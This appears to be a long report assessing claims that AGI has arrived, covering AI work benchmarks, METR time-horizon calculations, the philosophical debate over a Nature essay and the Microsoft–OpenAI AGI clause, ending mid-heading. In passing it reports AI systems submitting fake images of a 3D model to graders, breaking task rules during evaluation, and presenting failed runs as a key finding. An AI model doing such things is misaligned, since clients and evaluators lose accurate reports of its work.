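| Epoch Automation Reports | 11 tasks from one employer | Share of rubric items met | 65% (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Whole projects a client would accept | 16.1% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | Quality compared with an expert's work | Approaching experts (2025) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | Tasks passed on one attempt | 75.5% (September 2026) |
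| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields | Tasks passed in full | Average below 1% on the hardest tier (June 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Full marks or nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |

Opus 5.5 scored 73.5% on APEX-Agents but only 12% on GDPx when SemiAnalysis launched that test on 1 November. Both tests include law and finance. Because the same model took both, a gap this large must come mostly from which tasks the tests include and how testers mark them.

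An AI can score well on a rubric that gives partial credit and still rarely meet every requirement of a task. If it meets each of a report's ten requirements 90% of the time, and its mistakes fall at random, it averages 90% on the rubric but meets all ten requirements in only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its reports. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in the harder reports, so the true share would be higher. Even so, Epoch's 65% and the Remote Labor Index's 16.1% are less contradictory than they look. If Epoch had counted only tasks that it would accept without changes, its top-scoring AIs would have scored zero.

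The tasks also differ in how much the AI has to find out for itself. On APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, it starts with all the files it needs, but on Epoch's tasks it has to gather some of the context, as an employee would.

File types help explain why APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index give such different results even though both supply the files. APEX-Agents uses Google's office software, so the work is mostly documents and spreadsheets. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects involve 72 file types, including 3D models, audio and video. A language model can reread a contract it has drafted, but to check a ring design it has to open the right program and look at the ring from several angles. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier models' rings, but the claws holding the stone were still crude.

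Scores also depend on who grades the work. The Center for AI Safety tried using AI instead of people to grade the freelance projects. The AI graders ranked the models in roughly the right order but overrated GPT-5.5 by nearly three times and Opus 4.8 by about two and a half, 新智元 reports. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the model itself. If neither the AI worker nor the AI grader can use 3D software, both will miss the same flaws. High scores from automated graders therefore deserve some suspicion when the result is something other than text, code or numbers.

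### METR's time horizon, step by step

The nonprofit METR measures how long a task an AI can do, rather than what share of a set of tasks it can do. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for two hours, because it is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

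METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method that METR used until November:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. The set included 228 tasks, from ones that take a person a few seconds to ones that take more than eight hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
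3. It runs the AI on each task six times and records every success and failure.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the human time.
5. It reads off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and does the same for 80%.

The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

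Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and p is the AI's chance of success. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β is how much the left-hand side falls each time the task doubles in length. When p is 50%, p / (1 − p) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is the t for which log₂(t) = α/β.

An AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first third could rely on GPT-5 for those, even though its overall success rate was about 50%.

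### From 50% to 95%

Few employers would be happy with work that is right half the time. The formula can estimate a horizon at higher reliability. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes.

Twelve hours is 720 minutes, and going from 70 to 720 takes about 3.36 doublings. Over those doublings, the left-hand side of the formula falls from log(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386, to 0. So β is 1.386/3.36, or about 0.41. At 95% the left-hand side is log(0.95/0.05), which is 2.944. Dividing by β gives 7.14 doublings, so the 95% horizon is

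720 / 2^7.14 ≈ 5 minutes

The same curve gives these chances of success:

| Time a skilled person takes | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The drop from 12 hours to 5 minutes shows how much requiring higher reliability can shorten the tasks that AI can do unsupervised. But the 5-minute figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on the estimate of the 80% horizon. Halving that estimate from 70 minutes to 35 would cut the 95% horizon to about 1 minute, and doubling it to 140 would raise the 95% horizon to 22 minutes. Errors of that size are realistic, since METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

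The shape of the curve is also doubtful at that point. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If a model's chance of success is nearly the same across that range, a tiny change in its ability could move its 95% horizon from one end to the other.

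A few broken tasks can also distort the result at high reliability, because an AI that should succeed every time will still fail a task whose scoring program is faulty. METR gives this as one reason it doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one properly would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### The latest figures and their limits

On 20 November, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. METR originally found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

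The human times for the longest tasks are mostly estimates. In the previous task set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Faisal says that most human times in the November set are also estimates, so "a working week" is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

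The choice of tasks and the scoring method also affect the result. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on the scoring of runs in which the model broke the rules.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if those times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people. METR leaves out people who failed when it averages the times, and taking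 account of them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that METR's figures may be too low for this reason.

But there are stronger reasons to think the horizons overstate what AI can do in a real job. METR's testers were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. An employee who knows the project might need only a day or two for a task that METR counts as a week's work. The tasks are also self-contained and have clear instructions. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

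The November tasks that require judgement support this. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year ago every model was clearly below it. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict how fast AI will improve at them.

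Data from inside the AI companies suggests an even larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does there. By Naam's calculation, as Faisal reports it, the 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam derived those estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they aren't METR's own measurements. Employees may also give AI some tasks that nobody could do, which would make its horizon look shorter. But only a very large error would close a gap of that size, and OpenAI itself says its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

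A time horizon also depends on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that models' success rate on the Remote Labor Index didn't fall as projects got longer. A client with a list of freelance projects therefore couldn't use a time horizon to decide which ones to give to an AI.

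## How strong are the arguments that AGI is already here?

The most careful argument that AGI has arrived came out in February 2026, seven months before Astra. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an essay in *Nature*, that "insofar as individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do, too". The four academics work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. Unlike Brockman and Huang, they explained what they meant and answered the main objections.

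Their argument has four steps:

1. General intelligence means ability across many domains, with enough depth in each.
2. It doesn't require perfection, every possible skill, a human-like mind or superhuman ability.
3. We infer that other people have it from what they say and do, and we should judge machines the same way.
4. Current models say and do enough to qualify.

The arguments that AGI is already here are good support for the claim that AI has a kind of general intelligence, but weaker support for the claim that it can do nearly everything a human mind can, which is the definition of AGI they start from.

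### Breadth and depth

Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, lists the domains that Chen and colleagues have in mind: mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in these domains, not just producing something that sounds relevant. Chen and colleagues accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, so they reason from clear cases. A person has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, even if it is very good at arithmetic.

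The best objection to this step came from Daniel Story, in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of AGI, which requires a system to do nearly every cognitive task that people can. Later they dismiss tasks that involve controlling a body, arguing that requiring them would be biased towards humans. But a definition based on human tasks is already biased towards humans. Story points out that a brilliant alien with no body might be intelligent and still not meet the definition.

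*Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of extracts from the essay, includes a partial answer. Chen and colleagues say they are working out what the concept covers from examples such as Einstein, aliens and oracles, rather than stipulating a definition. This method is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the examples. Learning and initiative look optional if the example is an oracle that answers any question, but essential if it is a new employee.

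*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's reply to the essay, objects to the question itself. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer can be yes for some abilities and no for others. This fits the uneven abilities of current models better than a plain yes or no.

### What general intelligence doesn't require

The exclusions in the second step are sensible as general rules. Nobody knows everything, and nobody can control eight arms independently, as an octopus can. Chen and colleagues are also right that we shouldn't disqualify a machine for making mistakes when people make them too. They are less convincing when they use the same reasoning to dismiss particular weaknesses of current models.

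One objection is that models hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. Chen and colleagues reply that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A good answer, from a commenter on Daily Nous, is that a philosophy professor can usually tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, and you can then check whether their errors fall there. A model that can't identify the limits of its knowledge has a more serious problem than occasional error.

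Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but someone who needed another ten years to learn each new game would be a poor choice for a job that keeps changing. A better reply is that models learn slowly in training but can then pick up a new task quickly. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made this point in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, arguing that a model is general rather than narrow AI if it can follow a description of a task its designers never imagined. Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games support their argument.

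Critics also say that models lack goals of their own. Chen and colleagues accept this, but compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, found this argument much too hasty, because it is at least plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively, and the oracle example doesn't show otherwise. However, an accountant whose manager sets the goal still has to form dozens of smaller goals to reach it, and AI agents now do this too. The objection is strongest against systems that can only answer questions, which were already becoming less typical when the essay appeared.

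The reply to the objection that AI lacks a body cites Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Conner answers that Hawking had a body and was fully autonomous. People who think intelligence requires a body also usually care about feedback from the world rather than limbs. An AI agent gets some feedback when it runs a program and reads the error message, but much less than a child gets from exploring a kitchen.

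### Does it matter how a system produces its answers?

The third step is the most controversial. Chen and colleagues write that when we judge whether other people are intelligent, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads". We use inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. If a student solves a new problem and can answer questions about the solution, understanding explains this better than luck does.

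The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a large enough look-up table could pass any test conducted by keyboard. The table would list every possible conversation along with a good reply, and nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible. Even for chats of 300 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, it would need

27³⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴²⁹

entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table, but says it still proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. It does. But Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that intelligence is the best explanation of the answers, and a table bigger than the universe is a very bad explanation.

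Maudlin's other argument is better. A glance is usually enough to recognise real fruit in a shop, but it wouldn't be if you knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations. Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing, so a thoughtful-sounding paragraph is weaker evidence of thought from a model than from a person. This is a good reason to use harder tests, especially problems whose answers can't be in the training data. Maudlin goes further, saying that no output could be enough by itself, which would make even the hardest test useless.

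In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we can't treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Vannacci says we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour, whereas we can explain a language model's behaviour by its statistical training to predict the next word. Vannacci would accept that a system was AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did. In a longer post in Italian, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci adds that a system can be too complex to trace step by step without being mysterious in principle.

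Vannacci says this standard can be met, but it is hard to see how any machine could meet it, since everything a machine does results from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of neurons, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent. "It predicts the next word" also describes what developers trained the model to do, but reveals little about what the model had to learn to do it. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, distinguishes between a model's behaviour, its internal representations and the mechanisms that use them. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle what its representations and mechanisms are.

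Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make the strongest version of the objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the long version of another letter to *Nature*. They start from the idea that different processes can produce the same output. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could then do the same with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly about people.

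They also describe a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched. But when the evidence about a source was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or declined to give a firm rating, while the models tended to give a confident one. This is better evidence than the pigeons because it shows a hidden difference in process changing behaviour.

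The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes another example from 2018. A neural network classified skin lesions as benign or malignant very accurately, but it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler. Doctors often put a ruler beside a malignant lesion, so the shortcut worked on the test. A hospital that took its photographs differently could have got much worse results.

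The process therefore matters because it helps predict how a system will do on untested cases. That doesn't mean AGI has to work the way a brain does. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig separate the prescriptive criticism that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI from the empirical criticism that a system built differently won't work. Vannacci's criticism is prescriptive, so no test result could answer it. The news study supports an empirical criticism, which a better model could prove wrong.

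### Is the evidence good enough?

In the fourth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold medals at international olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They said in February that the leading models had met the first two. They don't require the third, since hardly any human meets it.

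Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that doing well on benchmarks is different from being robust, by which they mean coping with new, uncertain or changing conditions. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that higher scores can't show a system has everything general intelligence needs if the tests don't cover all of it. The Yale Review gives an example of fragility, a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, because small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that adding irrelevant details like the kiwis' size made every model they tested do substantially worse.

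Passing an exam designed for people is also much weaker evidence of broader ability in a model than in a person, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged even while arguing that AGI had arrived. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do many related things that weren't on it, but a model may have been trained on very similar questions.

Chen and colleagues can reply that they rely on many kinds of evidence rather than any single test. Their case for expert-level mathematics is far stronger now than it was in February, because models can't have memorised solutions to previously unsolved problems. But the expert tier also includes practical reasoning, where the evidence is much weaker. In July the best agent did acceptable work on about one freelance project in six, and in October Epoch AI wouldn't have accepted any of the models' work without changes. The models have clearly passed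 the conversational tier, but have passed the expert tier only in some domains.

### World models

In 2022, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun worries that such a system has no world model, an internal picture of how things work that it can use to predict what will happen. A child who has dropped enough cups knows what will happen to the next one, but a model that has only read about cups may only be able to predict which words usually follow "dropped".

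Chen and colleagues set a low bar for having a world model, requiring only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different, and they say that models can do this. They add that language contains much compressed knowledge about reality, which models can use in tasks such as suggesting what to test next in biology. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise believes that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. But he has also said that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people", so learning something about the world is evidently not enough to generalize as well as people do.

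Astra has since provided more direct evidence. While playing one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote down the position of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it, and worked out what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted that this was a symbolic world model, which he had been calling for for nearly a decade, often meeting hostility. He said "THE key question" was how robust this ability is, and still denied that success on these games proved AGI.

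This doesn't refute LeCun and Browning's claim, because Astra didn't learn from language alone. It also works from images, and OpenAI trained it by having it attempt tasks. For the same reason, their claim is no longer much of an argument against current systems. The remaining question is whether models that can represent a small game can also represent a workshop or a busy kitchen.

### Learning on the job

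*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the bluntest sceptical case, claiming that language models have made no progress on any of six problems that researchers must solve to reach AGI. These include continual learning (learning from experience without stopping), data efficiency and reliability. The claim is too strong, because the length of task models can complete has grown quickly, which would be odd if they hadn't become any more reliable.

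The objection about continual learning is much better. One commenter on *AGI is Here*, a February post on the forum LessWrong, argued that looking things up and summarising old work "only get you so far", and that continual learning requires changing how the models work rather than making them bigger. Another suspected that agents already had a weak version of it, because they can update their notes and written instructions and work in groups.

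A company can copy a note to a thousand agents at once, which is one advantage over human learning, but a note is still no substitute for skill built up through practice.

David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared the models' weaknesses to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. We don't say that people with the condition lack general intelligence. The comparison is a good defence of the claim that models are intelligent, but not of the claim that they can do almost every cognitive task a person can. Those tasks include remembering last month's work, which most jobs require.

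### Which criticisms have held up?

Several of the critics' factual claims from early 2026 now look weaker.

| Claim | Evidence since then | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI has solved only isolated and often obscure open problems | 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics resolved in six months | No longer true |
| AI struggles with long tasks | Recent models can complete some tasks that take a person about a week | Much weaker |
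| AI lacks world models | Astra built symbolic models of unfamiliar games | Weaker, but untested in most real settings |
| Small changes to a question throw AI off | The five best models passed 86% of families of easy questions on average | Weaker for text, largely stands for pictures |
| AI is too confident when evidence is thin | In Epoch's October test, Astra presented failed runs as a key finding | Stands, on limited evidence |
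| AI relies on people to set tasks and check results | People chose the mathematics problems, and Epoch's staff had to catch Astra's mistake | Stands, though AI needs less help |
| AI doesn't learn on the job | Notes and longer contexts help, but using a model doesn't change it | Stands |

Later results have weakened the claim about mathematics the most. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cited Terence Tao's view that AI's early results came mainly from quickly searching and recombining existing techniques, and added that some Erdős problems were unsolved because few people had worked on them. Lack of attention can't explain the later results on the problems that mathematicians discuss most. AI may still be recombining known techniques, but many human mathematicians do the same, and this wouldn't make the results less impressive.

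The criticisms that have held up are mostly about long tasks that have no automatic check and depend on what happened earlier. Employers have more reason to care about these criticisms than about the kiwi example.

### Sequoia's argument from usefulness

The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital tried to avoid the philosophical dispute in January 2026. Sequoia's *2026* defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and says that agents that can work on long tasks already have it. It says this takes knowledge, which a model gets from its initial training, the ability to reason about that knowledge, and the ability to keep trying until something works. Sequoia says coding agents had gained that last ability only in the previous few weeks.

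In its main example, a company founder asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, but these don't show who is good at the work, so it looks for conference speakers whose talks drew a strong response. It checks which of them have a real following among developers, then narrows the list to people who have recently been posting less, since they may be losing interest in their current jobs. Of the last three, it rejects one who has just changed jobs and another who has just raised money for a company. It then drafts an email to the third, completing the whole task in 31 minutes.

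The example shows why people find agents impressive, since nobody gave this one a list of steps. But the example ends before the candidate replies, so we can't tell whether the agent found the right person. She may have been posting less because she was on holiday. A recruiter's employer would judge the search by who took the job and how well they did it.

Sequoia's definition also leaves out which tasks an agent has to succeed at and how often. In the same article, Sequoia estimated that agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes and admitted that they sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path". By Sequoia's definition, a system could be AGI while failing at most office work, so a buyer would learn very little from the label. An agent like the ones Sequoia describes can still be well worth paying for, and Sequoia was right to expect rapid improvement.

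### Who is moving the goalposts?

Supporters of the AGI claim often accuse sceptics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Chen and colleagues complain about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success" and always predict failure just beyond what AI can currently do. The accusation is partly fair. A famous test of machine intelligence was once whether a machine could hold a conversation indistinguishable from a person's, and few sceptics changed their minds when models passed it.

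However, replacing a test is sometimes right. Quattrociocchi and colleagues mention Eugene Goostman, an earlier chatbot that reportedly passed a Turing test by using superficial conversational tricks on gullible judges. If a program can pass a test without the ability the test was supposed to detect, the test was a poor one. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say an insufficient test should be amended.

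We can fairly assess the charge of moving the goalposts by checking what a particular person said beforehand. Marcus does fairly well by this standard. He and Brundage fixed their ten tasks in 2024, and his demand for robustness dates back to at least 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig quoted him asking for "a robust, knowledge-driven approach to AI". The charge does hold against a critic who said that AI couldn't solve important open problems and now says that solving them doesn't matter.

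Enthusiasts change the standard for AGI too, by lowering it. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* criticizes businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters for usually relying on a much easier definition than matching people at any intellectual task. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, Huang's earlier declaration this year cited the popularity of AI agents. Popularity measures demand, which can also be high for narrow tools such as calculators.

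*AGI is Here* calls the latest models "minimum viable AGI", based on about two weeks of working with them, and accepts that people often use the term for something much grander. It judges the models by what its writer would probably have said in 2018 that AGI could do. One criterion is being flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks, which is much easier than doing them well. The writer later told commenters that the post was an attempt to explain a sense of alarm and wasn't meant as a rigorous argument.

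Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts have weakened the original meaning of AGI, partly by defining it in terms of economically useful work. The history doesn't fully support this claim. Gubrud's original sense already included replacing human intelligence in industry, while Goertzel's circle used the term mainly to mean breadth, so each side can cite an early source.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

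Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between these ideas didn't matter when AGI was a long way off, but the best systems now meet some definitions and fall well short of others, so people using the same word reach different conclusions. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has similarly compared AGI to a region whose borders matter only once you are close. A LessWrong commenter attributes a more practical version to the philosopher Toby Ord, in which hikers on a misty mountain may never agree on when they entered the cloud but need to agree on when to rope themselves together.

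Much of the dispute over the *Nature* essay is about what counts as general intelligence, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree. They could differ on whether it requires goals of one's own, a body or fast learning, whether a system has to match an average adult or a skilled professional, and whether a system that did everything a person can would count if it worked in a completely different way.

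Other parts of the dispute are about facts, and an experiment could settle them.

| Question | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Can AI learn on the job? | After three months in one job, does an agent's error rate on new cases fall as much as a new employee's? |
| Does AI know when its evidence is thin? | If researchers gradually remove the evidence about invented news sources, does a model's confidence fall in step with its accuracy? |
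| Do its world models work outside games? | Can it predict the results of actions that nobody has tried on unfamiliar physical objects, and adjust when something changes without warning? |
| Is it robust in ordinary work? | If employers pick tasks at random from last month's work, do graders who don't know who did what accept the AI's version as often as their staff's? |
| Can it work without human direction? | Given a broad aim and a budget for six months, how often does someone have to step in? |

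In the experiment on learning, researchers should also give the agent's notes to a fresh copy of the same model. If the copy immediately does as well as the agent, everything the agent learned is in the notes. Sceptics might say that this isn't real learning, but if the agent had improved as much as the new employee, the disagreement would only be about the meaning of "learning".

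## What depends on calling a system AGI?

Until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights when OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to decide when that had happened. They have since replaced that condition with fixed dates. People who write forecasts, bets and laws have the same problem, and they usually write their own definitions or avoid the term.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

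When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). According to CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, OpenAI later explained that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms didn't cover AGI. Microsoft could therefore build products on OpenAI's models for years and then have no right to the most valuable one if the board decided it was AGI.

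This gave OpenAI leverage. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

The charter's definition of AGI was too vague to settle such a dispute. In December 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for about $4 billion of revenue in 2024, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. At that rate, reaching $100 billion would have taken 25 years even if all the revenue had been profit. The test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures commercial success, so a popular program with one narrow use might pass it and a brilliant model might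 never do so if it had cheap competitors.

The companies have published summaries of their agreements but not the contracts. The table is based on Microsoft's statements of January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. It also uses CryptoSlate's account of the original exclusion and a detail from The Decoder about Microsoft's own AGI work. The API lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, and Azure is Microsoft's cloud service.

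| Right or payment | Before October 2025 | From 28 October 2025 | From 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | No stated role |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030, excluding AGI | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusivity | API only on Azure, through 2030 | Exclusive licence and API only on Azure, until AGI | Ended |
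| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Not listed separately | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Not allowed until 2030 | Allowed, with computing limits before AGI if it uses OpenAI's technology | Not mentioned |

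Under the October agreement, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, and Microsoft would keep the models and products even after AGI. But a verdict by the panel that AGI had been reached would still have ended the revenue share. Thurrott puts Microsoft's share at 20% of OpenAI's revenue, or $2 billion for every $10 billion, so a verdict one year earlier or later could have been worth billions. Microsoft's announcement did not name the panel's members or give the definition of AGI they would use.

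On 27 February, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. This was an inference, because the April announcement doesn't mention AGI, but in September Brockman said that no contract with Microsoft depended on the term, which supports Willison's reading.

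Under the new terms, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, however capable they become. This leaves much less to argue about, because anyone can check a date. It also ends the original plan to keep AGI out of a commercial investor's licence.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter includes a promise that also depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This is meant to avoid a race in which nobody has time to take precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but the charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

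No public record shows OpenAI invoking this promise. Others would find it hard to make OpenAI act on it, because OpenAI judges whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. Anthropic would be an obvious candidate, but the two companies' best models were roughly level in November. The promise also applies only if a rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so no rival can now trigger it if Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI.

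### How wording decides the date of a forecast

A forecast about AGI needs a resolution rule that states what counts as a yes and who decides. The forecasting site Metaculus has two well-known questions with different rules. The requirements for one, about "weakly general" AI, include passing a Turing test and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The other requires a system that can, among other things, assemble a complicated model car when given a suitable robot body. Someone who expects fast progress in software and slow progress in robotics should give the two questions very different dates. Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, so its outcome doesn't depend on whether robots can do them.

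A recent dispute over a threshold at Anthropic shows how much the exact words matter. The company's published safety policy describes a point at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
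2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In a report published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

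A forecasting question about whether AI had dramatically accelerated AI research could have been worded in at least three ways that week, and the answer would have depended on the wording. If the question was whether METR had found a doubling on well-specified tasks, the answer would have been yes from 5 November. If it required Anthropic to say that it had met the threshold, "may imminently" would not have been enough. If the question was whether AI alone had doubled the rate of progress, the answer could still have been no. For example, if AI was responsible for 60% of an increase from 1 to 2, the rate would have risen only to 1.6 without the other causes.

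Forecasting a specific milestone is usually more informative than giving a date for AGI, because readers can check the forecast even if they disagree about what to call the milestone. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. By 2030, he expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Patel calls this second milestone superintelligence, though some people would call it AGI.

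### What lawmakers ban instead

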